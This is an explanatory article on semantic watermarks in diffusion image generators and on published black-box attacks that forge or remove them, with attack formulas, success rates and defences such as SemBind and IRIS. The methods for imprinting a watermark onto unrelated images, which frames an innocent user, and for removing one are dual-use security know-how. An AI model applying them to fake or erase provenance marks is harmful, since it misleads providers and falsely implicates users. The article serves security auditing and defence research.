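# Forging and removing semantic watermarks in AI-generated images: the attacks of Müller et al. (CVPR 2025)

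## How a semantic watermark is put into an image and read back

A semantic watermark is a pattern hidden in the random noise from which an AI image generator starts a picture. The service provider, which runs the generator, can later recover the pattern from the finished picture and recognise the picture as its own. In June 2025, five researchers at Ruhr University Bochum showed at the computer vision conference CVPR that an outsider can copy the watermark onto other pictures or remove it. The attacks in their paper, *Black-Box Forgery Attacks on Semantic Watermarks for Diffusion Models* (Müller, Lukovnikov and colleagues, 2025), need one watermarked picture and an image generator unrelated to the provider's.

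Providers want these marks for detection and attribution. Detection means deciding whether a picture came from the provider's generator, so that the provider can claim copyright or flag it as AI-made. Attribution means working out which user made it, for instance when someone spreads harmful material. A forged mark makes both give wrong results. Müller and colleagues give the example of an attacker who copies the mark from a user's picture of a diving cat onto a photograph of the moon landing. The provider would then mistake the photograph for an AI image and name an innocent user as its maker.

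### From noise to picture, and back

The marks depend on how a latent diffusion model works. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced this design to save computing power. Earlier diffusion models worked directly on pixels, and training the strongest of them could take hundreds of days of GPU time. Most of the data in a digital image describes detail that nobody perceives, so a latent diffusion model works on a smaller array of numbers, called the latent. An autoencoder's encoder compresses pixels into a latent, and its decoder turns a latent back into pixels. Developers train the autoencoder separately and can reuse it for many generators.

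The generator starts by drawing a latent of random noise. For a picture of 512 by 512 pixels, Stable Diffusion, a widely used family of open models, draws 4 × 64 × 64 = 16,384 numbers from a standard Gaussian distribution, the bell curve centred on zero. A neural network then uses the user's text prompt to help estimate the noise in the latent, and a sampling rule removes a little of it. The generator repeats this step, commonly 50 times, until the latent is clean. The decoder then converts the latent into pixels in a single pass.

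A common sampling rule, DDIM (short for denoising diffusion implicit model), adds no further randomness along the way. Write z(t) for the latent at step t, counting down from pure noise to t = 0, n(t) for the network's noise estimate, and a(t) for a fixed schedule that rises towards 1 as the latent gets cleaner. Each step first guesses the clean latent and then moves part of the way towards it:

clean(t) = [z(t) − √(1 − a(t)) · n(t)] / √a(t)

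z(t−1) = √a(t−1) · clean(t) + √(1 − a(t−1)) · n(t)

If the model, settings and prompt are fixed, the initial noise determines the image. Changing the noise changes the arrangement of objects and the details, but the image remains equally faithful to the prompt. A watermark pattern in the noise affects the image's content in this way, which is why these watermarks are called "semantic".

To read the watermark, the provider must recover the starting noise. It does this by inversion, which runs the generator in reverse. The encoder turns the image into a latent, and the sampling rule then adds noise step by step.

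z(t+1) = √a(t+1) · clean(t) + √(1 − a(t+1)) · n(t)

The result is only an estimate, because an exact reversal would need the network's noise estimate for z(t+1), the latent that the step is trying to find. The formula uses n(t) instead, which is a good substitute only when the steps are small. The provider also usually doesn't know the prompt, so it inverts with an empty one. Ordinary handling of the picture, such as JPEG compression or blurring, adds a larger error because it shifts the latent from which inversion starts, and the shift grows with each step. Yang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *FARI*, argue that this damage causes much more error than the formula does. They trained a network to invert in a single step, including damaged pictures in the training. Single-step inversion is less accurate on clean pictures, but the network read watermarks from damaged ones more reliably than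 the usual 50-step procedure.

A usable watermark must therefore remain detectable even when it is read back inexactly. Tree-Ring and Gaussian Shading, the two designs that Müller and colleagues attacked, achieve this in different ways.

### Tree-Ring

*Tree-Ring Watermarks* (Wen, Kirchenbauer and colleagues, 2023) introduced the first watermark of this type. The method applies a Fourier transform to the initial noise, which expresses it as a sum of waves of different frequencies. It then overwrites a disc around the lowest frequencies with concentric rings. Each ring holds a single value drawn in advance from a Gaussian distribution, and together these values form the provider's key. After transforming the noise back, the method runs the generator as usual. Rings help the watermark survive rotation, because rotating an image rotates its Fourier transform by the same angle, which leaves the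 rings unchanged.

To check a picture for the mark, the provider inverts it, transforms the recovered noise, and adds up the squared differences between the values in the disc and the key, scaled by the variance of the recovered values. If the picture is unmarked, the recovered noise should be Gaussian, and the sum then follows a noncentral chi-squared distribution. The provider uses this distribution to calculate a p-value, the probability that an unmarked picture would match the key at least this closely by chance. A p-value below a chosen cut-off counts as detection.

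In theory, a p-value cut-off of 0.01 should give a false positive rate of 1 percent, meaning that 1 percent of unmarked pictures pass as marked. Müller and colleagues tested this with 5,000 marked and 5,000 clean pictures for each generator. The *Supplementary Material for Black-Box Forgery Attacks on Semantic Watermarks for Diffusion Models* reports that the cut-off that gave a 1 percent rate was between 0.016 and 0.026, depending on the generator. The p-value therefore doesn't exactly match the false positive rate, and a provider has to calibrate the cut-off for its own model. Even a rate of 1 percent is high for mass screening, because about 10,000 of every million unmarked pictures would pass as marked.

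A Tree-Ring watermark carries no message, so a detector can determine only whether it is present. Wen and colleagues left open whether a provider could give every user a separate key.

### Gaussian Shading

A year later, *Gaussian Shading* (Yang, Zeng et al., 2024) presented a watermark that carries a message and can therefore identify a user. In the standard setting the message has 256 bits. The method copies it 64 times to get 16,384 bits, one for each number in the initial noise. It then encrypts the whole string with ChaCha20, a standard cipher, so that the bits look like fair coin tosses. Each encrypted bit sets the sign of one noise value, with 0 for negative and 1 for positive. The size of the value stays random.

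Besides providing secrecy, the encryption makes the signs look random. Since the sizes follow the bell curve, the marked noise is statistically indistinguishable from ordinary noise, and the marked pictures are as good and as varied as unmarked ones. Tree-Ring lacks this guarantee because its rings alter the distribution of the noise. The guarantee depends on careful use of the cipher. Thietke, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Towards A Correct Usage of Cryptography in Semantic Watermarks for Diffusion Models*, found problems in the original proof and its treatment of keys, and supplied a new proof. The provider should draw a fresh key or a fresh nonce (a number used once) for every picture. Some later studies reused both, which made the pictures less varied and let attackers learn the common pattern by comparing many pictures. Müller and colleagues drew new ones each time, so their attacks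 do not exploit this mistake.

The provider reads the message by reversing the procedure. It inverts the image, notes the sign of each recovered value, decrypts the resulting string and takes a majority vote among the 64 copies of each bit. Even if inversion got 30 percent of the signs wrong, independently of one another, the vote would still return the right bit more than 99.9 percent of the time.

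Fewer copies would leave room for a longer message but make it harder to recover reliably. Yang, Zeng and colleagues measured bit accuracy, the share of message bits recovered correctly, after nine kinds of damage to the picture. It averaged 0.97 with 64 copies of a 256-bit message and 0.73 with 4 copies of a 4,096-bit message. An unmarked picture scores about 0.5 because each bit has a one-in-two chance of matching.

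### How many bits must match

That last figure determines where the provider sets the bar. An unmarked picture matches a given 256-bit message in 128 places on average, with a standard deviation of 8. The probability that it matches in more than τ places is the chance of more than τ heads in 256 fair tosses:

FPR(τ) = (1 / 2²⁵⁶) · Σ C(256, i), summed over i = τ + 1 to 256

C(256, i) is the number of ways to choose i places out of 256. If the provider tolerates one false alarm in a million and uses a single message for all its images, it must require more than 166 of the 256 bits to match, a bit accuracy above 0.648.

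Attribution demands more. The provider now gives every user a different message, compares the recovered bits with all of them and picks the closest. Each comparison is another chance for an accidental match. With N users the false positive rate becomes

FPR(τ, N) = 1 − (1 − FPR(τ))ᴺ ≈ N · FPR(τ)

If each comparison wrongly matches one unmarked picture in a million, checking against 100,000 users would wrongly match almost one in ten. Keeping the overall rate at one in a million requires an error rate of about one in a hundred billion per comparison, which raises the threshold to more than 181 of 256 matching bits, or 0.707. Müller and colleagues used this stricter threshold in all their tests of Gaussian Shading, for both detection and attribution. They also kept it for generators with larger latents, where they made more copies of the same 256 bits.

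Yang, Zeng and colleagues checked the formulas against 50,000 ordinary photographs and found a close fit. A sample of that size can confirm rates only down to roughly one in ten thousand, so the one-in-a-million figure relies on the formulas alone. That figure also covers only accidental matches, because the calculation assumes a picture with no connection to the provider's messages. It sets no limit on how often a deliberately altered picture will pass.

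### What made these marks attractive, and what they took for granted

Older watermarks alter the finished picture, which can degrade it. Duong, Lei and Lau (2026) point out in *PGID* that other watermarks require the provider to retrain part of the generator, which takes considerable computing power. A semantic watermark changes only the initial noise, so a provider can add it to an existing service without training anything.

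A semantic watermark also withstands ordinary editing. Yang, Zeng and colleagues tested several watermarks against strong JPEG compression, cropping, blurring and six other kinds of damage, with the false positive rate held at one in a million. On Stable Diffusion 2.1 they still detected, on average, 99.6 percent of Gaussian Shading marks, 90.6 percent of Tree-Ring marks, and 49.6 percent of marks from Stable Signature, a method that retrains the decoder. They were testing their own method, Gaussian Shading, and used a variant of Tree-Ring without the rings, but Wen and colleagues had also found Tree-Ring far more robust than older watermarks. These tests modeled an attacker who tries to erase a mark with common image manipulations.

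The designers relied on keeping the model secret to defend against a more skilled attacker. Inversion requires a generator's parameters, so Wen and colleagues concluded that only the model's owner could verify a Tree-Ring mark. They saw this as an advantage because attackers could not check whether their manipulations had worked. Yang, Zeng and colleagues also assumed that the model would stay secret, but they showed what would happen if it did not. They inverted a user's harmless picture with the provider's own model, then generated new content from the recovered noise with a different prompt. The provider's check traced the result to the innocent user. They advised guarding the model against leaks.

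This advice helps only if an attacker needs that particular model, but *Reject and Report* (2026) notes that inversion requires no secret key and that anyone can run it with a substitute generator, though with a larger error. Encryption does not solve this problem. *Secure Seed-Based Multi-bit Watermarking for Diffusion Models from First Principles* (2026) observes that Gaussian Shading's encrypted bits can be read from the signs of the noise. A forger can copy these bits without decrypting them.

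Müller and colleagues test the assumption with two forgery attacks and one removal attack. In each, the attacker has no access to the target model (the provider's watermarked generator) and uses a different generator, the proxy model, instead. The proxy recovers the noise less accurately than the target model would, but a forgery can succeed despite some errors. With 100,000 users, it needs more than 181 of 256 bits to be correct, and the majority vote that corrects errors from JPEG compression also corrects the forger's errors.

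## Testing a watermark with the three attacks: procedure and results

Müller and colleagues propose their attacks as a security audit to test whether an outsider can forge or remove a semantic watermark. Imprint-Forgery adds the watermark to an existing image, Imprint-Removal removes it from a watermarked one, and Reprompting generates a new image with it. Each attack begins by inverting a single watermarked image with the proxy model.

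### How the attacks work

Imprint-Forgery needs a cover image, such as an ordinary photograph. Write E for the proxy's encoder and I for inversion with the proxy. The estimated noise of the marked picture is

z* = I(E(marked picture))

The attack looks for a change δ to the cover image's latent that brings the cover's own inverted noise close to z*. It does this by reducing the squared distance between the two:

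L(δ) = ‖ I(E(cover image) + δ) − z* ‖²

At each step, the attack calculates which change to δ would shrink the distance fastest and moves δ slightly in that direction. The decoder then turns the altered latent into pixels. If the provider's generator inverts this image to similar noise, the provider detects its own watermark in it. More steps bring the noise closer to z*, which makes the attack more likely to succeed, but they also change the image more and lower its quality.

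Imprint-Removal uses the same procedure, but it starts from the marked picture and aims at the negated noise, −z*:

L(δ) = ‖ I(E(marked picture) + δ) + z* ‖²

Negating the noise works against both watermarks. Gaussian Shading stores each bit in the sign of a noise value, so reversing the signs reverses the bits. In Tree-Ring, the rings take the opposite values and no longer resemble the key. The noise follows a bell curve that is symmetric around zero, so the negated noise is as plausible a starting point for a picture as the original.

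In reprompting, the attacker gives the proxy z* as its initial noise, together with any prompt, and the proxy generates a picture of what the prompt describes, without any search. Yang, Zeng and colleagues had already done this to Gaussian Shading with the provider's own model, whereas Müller and colleagues use a different model. Their stronger variant, Reprompt+, tries three prompts per marked picture for Tree-Ring. For Gaussian Shading, it also redraws the recovered noise three times, which makes nine attempts per picture.

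### The design of the tests

In the main tests, the researchers used Stable Diffusion 2.1 as the proxy and attacked four target models. They made the first, SD2.1-Anime, by further training the proxy's denoising network on 10,000 captioned anime pictures. It represents a provider that adapts a public model and considers the result different enough to be safe. SDXL is a larger Stable Diffusion model with a different autoencoder. PixArt-Σ removes noise with a transformer instead of the U-Net, an older network design used in the Stable Diffusion models. FLUX.1 also uses a transformer, but its latent has 16 channels (layers of numbers), while the other models' latents have four.

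The researchers generated 100 watermarked images for each combination of imprint attack, target and watermark. For forgery, they used 100 photographs from MS-COCO, a public collection of everyday scenes, as cover images. Basic Reprompting used 1,000 watermarked images per target and watermark, and Reprompt+ used 100. The new prompts came from a dataset of prompts for inappropriate images, because a provider has most to fear from harmful images that carry its watermark.

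During the imprint attacks, the researchers ran the provider's check on the altered picture every ten steps to measure the results. An attacker without access to the check would have to choose a number of steps without knowing whether the forgery had succeeded. However, the attacker doesn't need to know the provider's sampling rule. In a smaller test on SDXL, with 30 attacks per setting, the attacker's choice between two common rules made little difference.

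### Forgery

FLUX.1 is the target least like the proxy. Before the attack, the cover images had an average bit accuracy of 0.49 for Gaussian Shading, about chance level, and none reached the 0.707 needed to pass the check. After 20 steps of Imprint-Forgery, the average was 0.67 and 26 percent passed. After 50 steps, it was 0.74 and 66 percent passed. After 150 steps, the average was 0.81, so about a fifth of the message was still wrong, but 95 percent of the images passed.

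Such an imperfect copy can pass because a majority vote decides each message bit. FLUX.1's latent holds 65,536 numbers, enough for 256 copies of each bit. If the forged picture gave the right sign for only 52 percent of those numbers, with independent errors, the vote would recover about 74 percent of the message bits, which is above the threshold. Real errors may not be independent, so this is only a rough guide to how close the forger must get.

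The researchers compared the message recovered from each Gaussian Shading forgery that passed the watermark test with the messages of 100,000 simulated users. The closest match was always the user whose image had supplied the watermark, so each of these forgeries was attributed to the wrong person.

The other targets were easier. The table gives the percentage of forgeries that each provider's check accepted, with Imprint-Forgery measured after 150 steps.

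| Watermark and target | Imprint-Forgery | Reprompting | Reprompt+ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gaussian Shading, SD2.1-Anime | 100 | 98 | 100 |
| Gaussian Shading, SDXL | 100 | 99 | 100 |
| Gaussian Shading, PixArt-Σ | 96 | 93 | 100 |
| Gaussian Shading, FLUX.1 | 95 | 66 | 88 |
| Tree-Ring, SD2.1-Anime | 100 | 90 | 100 |
| Tree-Ring, SDXL | 99 | 97 | 100 |
| Tree-Ring, PixArt-Σ | 84 | 88 | 99 |
| Tree-Ring, FLUX.1 | 23 | 13 | 35 |

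Each imprint test used 100 pictures, so small differences mean little. A result of 95 out of 100 is compatible with a true rate from about 89 to 98 percent. The low figures for Tree-Ring on FLUX.1 are far below that range. The improvement from Reprompting to Reprompt+ there is roughly what repetition alone would produce. If each attempt has a 13 percent chance of success, at least one of three independent attempts succeeds 34 percent of the time.

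This weak result is probably due in part to how the researchers installed Tree-Ring on FLUX.1. They kept the original software's default, which writes the rings into a single channel of the latent. FLUX.1 has 16 channels, while the other targets have four, and Müller and colleagues note that this made the signal weaker. A faint mark is harder to copy, but in the removal tests this one was also the easiest to destroy.

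The detection thresholds also differed, allowing a false positive rate of one in a million for Gaussian Shading and one in a hundred for Tree-Ring. The looser threshold makes forgery easier. Tree-Ring's forgery rates would be lower under a stricter one, so we can't tell from the table which design is inherently safer.

### Removal

Imprint-Removal left no detectable Gaussian Shading marks on any target after 100 steps. After 20 steps, the provider still detected 4 percent of the marks on SD2.1-Anime but 94 percent on PixArt-Σ. After 50 steps, it detected marks only on PixArt-Σ, at 18 percent.

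Longer attacks pushed average bit accuracy well below the 0.5 of an unmarked picture, to between 0.02 and 0.34 at 150 steps. A score of 0.02 means that nearly every bit is reversed, which is as unlikely by chance as a score of 0.98. A provider that also searched for the reversed message could therefore recognise many of these pictures as its own. An attacker could avoid this by stopping near 0.5, but would have to do so without seeing the score.

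Tree-Ring was somewhat harder to remove. After 150 steps, the provider still detected 3 percent of marks on SD2.1-Anime, 12 percent on SDXL and 14 percent on PixArt-Σ. On FLUX.1, detection fell to 7 percent after 20 steps and to zero by step 50. The lax standard makes removal harder because even a faint trace of the rings counts as a detection.

Older removal methods did much worse on Gaussian Shading. One of them, regeneration, adds noise to a picture and then uses another model to remove the noise. According to the *Supplementary Material for Black-Box Forgery Attacks on Semantic Watermarks for Diffusion Models*, the provider detected at least 97 percent of Gaussian Shading marks after regeneration on three target models, and 64 percent on FLUX.1. Two methods that make small, calculated changes to the pixels left at least 99 percent of the marks detectable on all four models.

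An attacker may not need any of these methods if moving the pixels is enough to defeat the provider's check. Müller and colleagues found that cropping a picture and enlarging the remainder badly disturbed both watermarks. Rotation and scaling were a particular problem for Gaussian Shading. Tree-Ring's rings were supposed to survive rotation, but *Forging Tree-Ring* (Tamim, Toufique and Islam, 2026) describes a reproduction by Hwang and colleagues that casts doubt on this. They measured detection on rotated pictures by AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a marked picture above an unmarked one. The original work had reported 0.935, but Hwang and colleagues got 0.463, no better than guessing. They traced the gap to the autoencoder, because rotating the pixels does not simply rotate the latent.

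### Visible damage and computing time

An imprinted picture is useful to an attacker only if it still looks like the original. Müller and colleagues measured the damage in two ways. The peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR, is based on the mean squared difference between corresponding pixel values (MSE). For pixels with values from 0 to 255 it is

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(255² / MSE)

PSNR is measured in decibels, and a higher value means less damage. It does not depend on where in the picture the changes are. LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) is designed to match human judgement more closely. It passes both pictures through a neural network trained on images and compares the extracted features. Identical pictures score 0, and larger values mean a more visible difference.

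The supplement published with the conference paper gives PSNR values of about 30 decibels for forgeries. Müller and colleagues later corrected these values to roughly 20 to 24 decibels. The correction raises the typical pixel error from about 8 levels out of 255 to between 16 and 26, and errors that large can be visible.

How much a viewer notices depends on the picture. The attack concentrates its changes on edges. Small faces and lettering can change noticeably, while the outline of a dark object against a bright background may look almost untouched. An attacker can mask details like faces and lettering to keep the attack from altering them. Forgeries against PixArt-Σ and FLUX.1 usually showed more damage than the others because they needed more steps to pass. Reprompting avoids this problem because it generates a new picture, but for the same reason the attacker can't use it to mark an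 existing photograph.

The imprint attacks take 25 to 40 minutes for 150 steps on one NVIDIA A40, a data-centre graphics card, so a single card could process 35 to 60 pictures a day. That pace would hinder someone trying to flood a provider with forgeries, but it does little to protect an individual user from a false accusation. Many forgeries need far fewer steps. On SDXL, 99 percent of Gaussian Shading forgeries passed after 20 steps, which would take about three to five minutes at the same pace. Reprompting takes between 30 seconds and two minutes, including the time to generate the marked picture and run the provider's check.

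### The averaging attack and reused keys

An earlier attack required no image generator at all. Yang, Ci and colleagues (2024), in *Steganalysis on Digital Watermarking*, treated the watermark as a fixed pattern added to every picture. They averaged up to 5,000 marked pictures, averaged the same number of unmarked ones, and subtracted the second average from the first:

pattern = average(marked pictures) − average(unmarked pictures)

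The contents of the individual pictures largely cancel out, leaving what they have in common. For Tree-Ring, this was a faint ripple spreading from the corners. Subtracting the ripple from a marked picture removed the watermark, and adding it to a clean picture forged one. The unmarked pictures could be any collection from the internet.

Müller and colleagues ran this averaging attack against their own four targets. It forged Tree-Ring about as well as Imprint-Forgery on three of them and much better on FLUX.1, where 90 percent of forgeries passed when the attacker averaged 1,000 or more pictures. Tree-Ring on FLUX.1 is much easier to forge than the single-picture attacks suggest, but the attacker must collect many pictures that carry the same key. Forgeries made from only ten pictures passed the check fairly often but were visibly distorted. A provider can also make averaging harder by using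 several keys. When Yang, Ci and colleagues mixed three Tree-Ring patterns in the attacker's collection, the detector's AUC after attempted removal rose from below 0.2 to above 0.7.

Yang, Ci and colleagues reported that averaging reduced Gaussian Shading's bit accuracy to 0.56, close to chance. But when Müller and colleagues averaged 5,000 pictures, bit accuracy stayed at 0.99 or higher and no forgery passed. They attribute the difference to the earlier experiment's reuse of the cipher's key and nonce, which gave every picture noise with the same signs. With a fresh nonce for each picture, the signs differ and cancel out in the average.

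Reusing a nonce has other drawbacks. Thietke and colleagues describe how someone with two pictures made under the same key and nonce could invert both, notice that the signs largely agree, and conclude that the pictures carry a watermark. They also found that reuse made the pictures less varied. The average LPIPS distance between pictures was 0.55 with reuse, compared with 0.63 both without a watermark and when each picture had its own nonce.

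With fresh nonces, though, the provider must keep every nonce it has used and try them all whenever it checks a picture, because Gaussian Shading has no robust way to store the nonce in the picture itself. A service that has made ten million pictures would need up to ten million decryptions per check. Fresh nonces protect against averaging but not against a forger who copies the signs from a single genuine picture, because that picture's nonce is already in the provider's records.

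### A small replication

Tamim and colleagues repeated the Reprompting attack on Tree-Ring in 2026, with SDXL as the target and Stable Diffusion 2.1 as the proxy. They used free cloud hardware with much less memory than the original researchers had. The provider's check accepted five of the six forgeries, all six genuine pictures and none of the six unmarked ones. Each attack took about five and a half minutes.

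Müller and colleagues reported 97 percent for this pairing. Five out of six is compatible with that figure, but also with a true rate as low as 44 percent. The replication used the original researchers' released code and a single watermark key, and it did not test Gaussian Shading or the imprint attacks. It confirms that others can run Reprompting with few resources, but does little to narrow the estimate of the success rate.

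Tamim and colleagues also recorded the statistic used for each Tree-Ring decision, the scaled sum of squared differences from the key. It averaged 1,097 for genuine pictures, 1,391 for forgeries and 1,624 for unmarked pictures. The one rejected forgery scored 1,558, within the range of the unmarked pictures. The five accepted forgeries matched the key less closely than genuine pictures usually did, but the provider's check returns only a p-value, and all five p-values were below the cut-off.

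## Choosing a defence: why forgeries transfer between models and what reduces them

The attacks work because different image generators recover similar noise from the same picture. Müller and colleagues tested how widely this holds by running basic Reprompting between seven models. They paired each model as target with each of the seven as proxy, including itself, and ran 100 attacks per watermark on each of the 49 pairings. The models were Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, SDXL, PixArt-Σ, Waifu Diffusion (a community adaptation of Stable Diffusion 1.4), Common Canvas and Mitsua Diffusion One. The last two share Stable Diffusion's architecture, but their developers trained them from scratch on different pictures.

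Gaussian Shading forgeries kept nearly all their message bits when transferred between Stable Diffusion 1.5, Stable Diffusion 2.1 and Waifu Diffusion. They also transferred well to and from Common Canvas and Mitsua. Adapting a public model gives a provider little protection. Forgeries became less accurate as the researchers trained SD2.1-Anime further away from the proxy, but the decline levelled off after about 4,000 steps, with average bit accuracy still above the pass mark.

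### How unrelated the models are

Similarities between autoencoders partly explain why forgeries transfer between models. Müller and colleagues encoded 100 photographs with each model and compared the resulting latents. Common Canvas has the same autoencoder as Stable Diffusion 2.1, with all weights matching to within 0.001, and SDXL's autoencoder closely resembles PixArt-Σ's. Models with different names, developers and training images can therefore share the part that converts between pixels and latents, so "unrelated" is too strong a word for some of the 49 pairings. It fits three of the four main targets better, because their autoencoders differ from the proxy's.

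Forgeries tended to succeed between models with similar autoencoders, but that similarity doesn't fully explain why they transfer. Mitsua's autoencoder behaves differently from all the others, yet forgeries passed easily between Mitsua and Common Canvas. The denoising networks may explain the rest. Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Forgery Attacks on Semantic Watermarks in Black-Box Settings*, point out that such networks learn to approximate the same mathematical quantity, which depends on the data and the noise schedule, not on the architecture.

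### The error that remains

Lee and colleagues also argue that transfer has a limit. They treat a forger as someone decompressing a damaged file, who must reconstruct the provider's noise from incomplete information. Write D for the mean squared error of the reconstruction, R for the information available to the forger in bits per noise value, and σ² for the variance of the noise. K measures the mismatch between the models. It is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far two probability distributions differ, between what the target and the proxy would each infer from the same marked picture. The smallest achievable error then satisfies

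D ≥ K + σ² · 2^(−2(R − P)), where P = ½ · log₂(1 + K/σ²)

The penalty P reduces the information that the forger can use. With unlimited information the second term disappears, but K remains, so extra computing cannot bring the error to zero. The result assumes that both models' inferences follow bell curves of equal width. Within this simplified setting, the proof adds K to the error without deriving it from the attack. K also depends on the proxy, so a forger can reduce K by finding a closer proxy.

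For Gaussian Shading on SDXL, the mean squared error between the original noise and the noise the provider recovers was 0.43 for genuine pictures and 1.24 for forgeries made with Stable Diffusion 2.1. When Stable Diffusion 2.1 was both target and proxy, the errors were 0.22 and 0.53. K should be zero in that case, so the difference between genuine and forged pictures must have another source. Lee and colleagues attribute it to inexact inversion, which leaves an error even when the attacker has the provider's model.

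This floor doesn't stop forgery, because a forger needs only enough correct bits to pass. A rough calculation shows how much room that leaves. If the original and recovered noise both have variance 1 and correlation ρ, then

mean squared error = 2 − 2ρ

share of correct signs = ½ + arcsin(ρ)/π

An error of 1.24 corresponds to a correlation of 0.38 and about 62 percent correct signs. With 64 copies of each bit and independent errors, a majority vote would recover about 98 percent of the message, far above the pass mark. The average forgery would fail only once the error reached about 1.8, close to the value of 2 for two unrelated noise patterns. Assuming independent errors overstates the forger's chances, though. The same calculation would predict near-certain success on FLUX.1, where a third of reprompted forgeries failed.

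### Stricter thresholds and less tolerant codes

The simplest defence is to require a closer match before accepting a watermark as genuine. Müller and colleagues tested this on SD2.1-Anime and PixArt-Σ by comparing forgeries with genuine pictures after ordinary edits, including JPEG compression, added noise, a 3-degree rotation and a slight crop. No threshold separated the two groups, because any threshold strict enough to reject the forgeries would also reject many of the edited genuine pictures.

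In *SemBind*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) attacked Gaussian Shading on Stable Diffusion 2.1, using the same model as the proxy. After 50 steps of Imprint-Forgery, the forgeries had an average bit accuracy of 99.98 percent, higher than the 99.66 percent for genuine pictures that had been blurred.

Two other adjustments fail. A provider can switch to a sampling rule that inverts less accurately, which lowers the scores of forgeries, but it also lowers the scores of genuine images, so the provider has to loosen its threshold. A provider can also use a longer message, but going from 256 to 512 bits lowers the bit accuracy a forgery needs from 0.707 to 0.646 at the same false positive rate, because an unwatermarked image is less likely to match a given fraction of a longer message by chance.

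The PRC watermark uses a different code from Gaussian Shading: a pseudorandom code, which is an error-correcting code whose output looks like random bits to anyone without the key. As in Gaussian Shading, the code shapes the initial noise, and the provider decodes the message after inversion. Many PRC-marked pictures still look unmarked when examined together, an advantage over Gaussian Shading, whose guarantee covers only one picture at a time.

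The two 2026 papers seem to disagree about whether PRC resists forgery. Lee and colleagues found that it greatly reduced forgery unless the attacker had the provider's own model. But when Zhang and colleagues targeted Stable Diffusion 2.1, 93 to 95 percent of reprompted forgeries passed with the same model as the proxy, and 93 to 94 percent passed with Stable Diffusion 1.5.

The choice of attacker model explains most of the difference. Zhang and colleagues call Stable Diffusion 1.5 a mismatched proxy, but its autoencoder is very similar to the target's, and it was among the models with near-perfect transfer in the 49 pairings. A PRC watermark therefore seems to remain detectable despite the small errors from a closely related model, but not the larger errors from a distant one. PRC could help a provider with a distinctive private generator, but it offers little protection to one that has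 adapted a public model.

### Tying the mark to the content

In all these designs the provider reads the mark without considering what the picture shows. SemBind adds that link to an existing watermark. Before making the requested picture, the provider generates an ordinary one from the same prompt. A private neural network turns this picture into a code of 1,024 bits, which should be nearly the same for all pictures from one prompt and differ in about half its bits between prompts. The provider repeats the code across the latent, shuffles it with a secret key and uses it to flip the signs of some noise values:

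marked noise = S × original watermark noise, with each entry of S equal to +1 or −1

To check a picture, the provider recomputes the code from the picture's content and uses it to reverse the sign flips. If a forger has moved the noise to a picture with different content, the recomputed code flips the wrong signs and scrambles the message. Flipping signs doesn't change the distribution of Gaussian noise, so the method preserves picture quality and any guarantee that the original watermark is undetectable.

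The table shows the percentage of forgeries accepted without and with SemBind. The target was Stable Diffusion 2.1, the original prompts came from a collection written for Stable Diffusion, and the imprint attacks ran for 150 steps. Gaussian Shading++ is a successor to Gaussian Shading that uses a pseudorandom code to protect its random seed.

| Watermark | Imprint, SD2.1 proxy | Imprint, SD1.5 proxy | Reprompting, SD2.1 proxy | Reprompting, SD1.5 proxy |
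|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Tree-Ring | 100 → 2 | 100 → 1 | 99 → 54 | 100 → 48 |
| Gaussian Shading | 100 → 7 | 100 → 5 | 100 → 60 | 100 → 56 |
| PRC | 100 → 25 | 100 → 2 | 95 → 51 | 94 → 12 |
| Gaussian Shading++ | 100 → 49 | 100 → 9 | 91 → 43 | 69 → 15 |

SemBind nearly stops imprinting for Tree-Ring and Gaussian Shading. When the original prompts were MS-COCO captions, the acceptance rates against the matching proxy were also low, at 8 and 10 percent. Reprompting still succeeded about half the time in the table, but with the MS-COCO captions it succeeded only 14 percent of the time for Tree-Ring and 6 percent for Gaussian Shading.

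Zhang and colleagues attribute the gap to their training data, 88 percent of which came from MS-COCO prompts. Codes for different Stable Diffusion prompts differed in only 429 of 1,024 bits on average, compared with 509 for MS-COCO. The other 58 percent of the bits match even though the prompts differ, so a majority vote can often still recover the message. More varied training data might narrow the gap, but SemBind cannot reject a forgery that fits the original prompt, because it is designed to give such images nearly the same code.

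On FLUX.1, with Stable Diffusion 2.1 as the proxy, SemBind reduced the acceptance rate for imprint forgeries of Gaussian Shading from over 90 percent to none in 100. It reduced the rate for reprompted forgeries to at most 1 percent. This is the most encouraging result for a provider whose model differs greatly from public ones.

The loss of robustness depends on the watermark. On the Stable Diffusion prompts, average detection across six kinds of edit fell from 99.8 to 99.3 percent for Gaussian Shading and from 99.5 to 94.0 percent for PRC. On a larger and more varied prompt collection, detection of PRC fell from 97.8 to 88.7 percent. The six edits did not include rotation or cropping, which disturb these watermarks most. The provider also has to generate a second picture for every request, train the network once, and keep both the network and the shuffling key secret.

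Zhang and colleagues tried two ways around the defence. They trained five copies of the network on the same data, varying only the random seed, and the copies' codes disagreed in about half their bits. Someone who knows the training data and method therefore can't simply rebuild the provider's network. They also pasted a harmless picture of a cat over the forged image. The combined image's code stayed far from the cat picture's code until the cat picture covered about 90 percent of the image's width and height. Neither test involved an attacker who searches for small pixel changes that shift the code. Such an attacker would have a starting point, because the private network builds on DINOv2, a public image-recognition model.

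### Binding the mark to the finished picture

SemBind takes its code from a stand-in picture, and an earlier scheme called SEAL takes its code from a description of one. *IRIS* (Feng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses the picture that the user will receive. It generates the picture, extracts a 24-bit code from its content and combines the code with a secret key to produce a ring pattern unique to that code. It then goes back to step 40 of 50 and repeats the last ten steps while blending in the ring. The picture barely changes because the ring is added so late. To check a picture, the provider recomputes the code, allows for a few wrong bits and looks for the corresponding ring.

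In tests on Stable Diffusion 2.1, the provider's check accepted 1 percent of reprompted IRIS forgeries, compared with 70 percent for SEAL, 94 percent for Tree-Ring and 100 percent for Gaussian Shading. Feng and colleagues had set every threshold to accept 1 percent of unmarked pictures, so the IRIS forgeries passed no more often than pictures without a mark. SEAL's result shows that forgeries can still pass often when a mark is bound only to a rough description.

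IRIS also accepted 1 percent of forgeries from an attack that slightly changes a cover image to bring its latent close to that of a marked picture, without working through the full inversion. This is weaker evidence because the same attack forged Tree-Ring only 10 percent of the time. IRIS was not tested against Imprint-Forgery, which succeeded against Tree-Ring in every case when the proxy matched.

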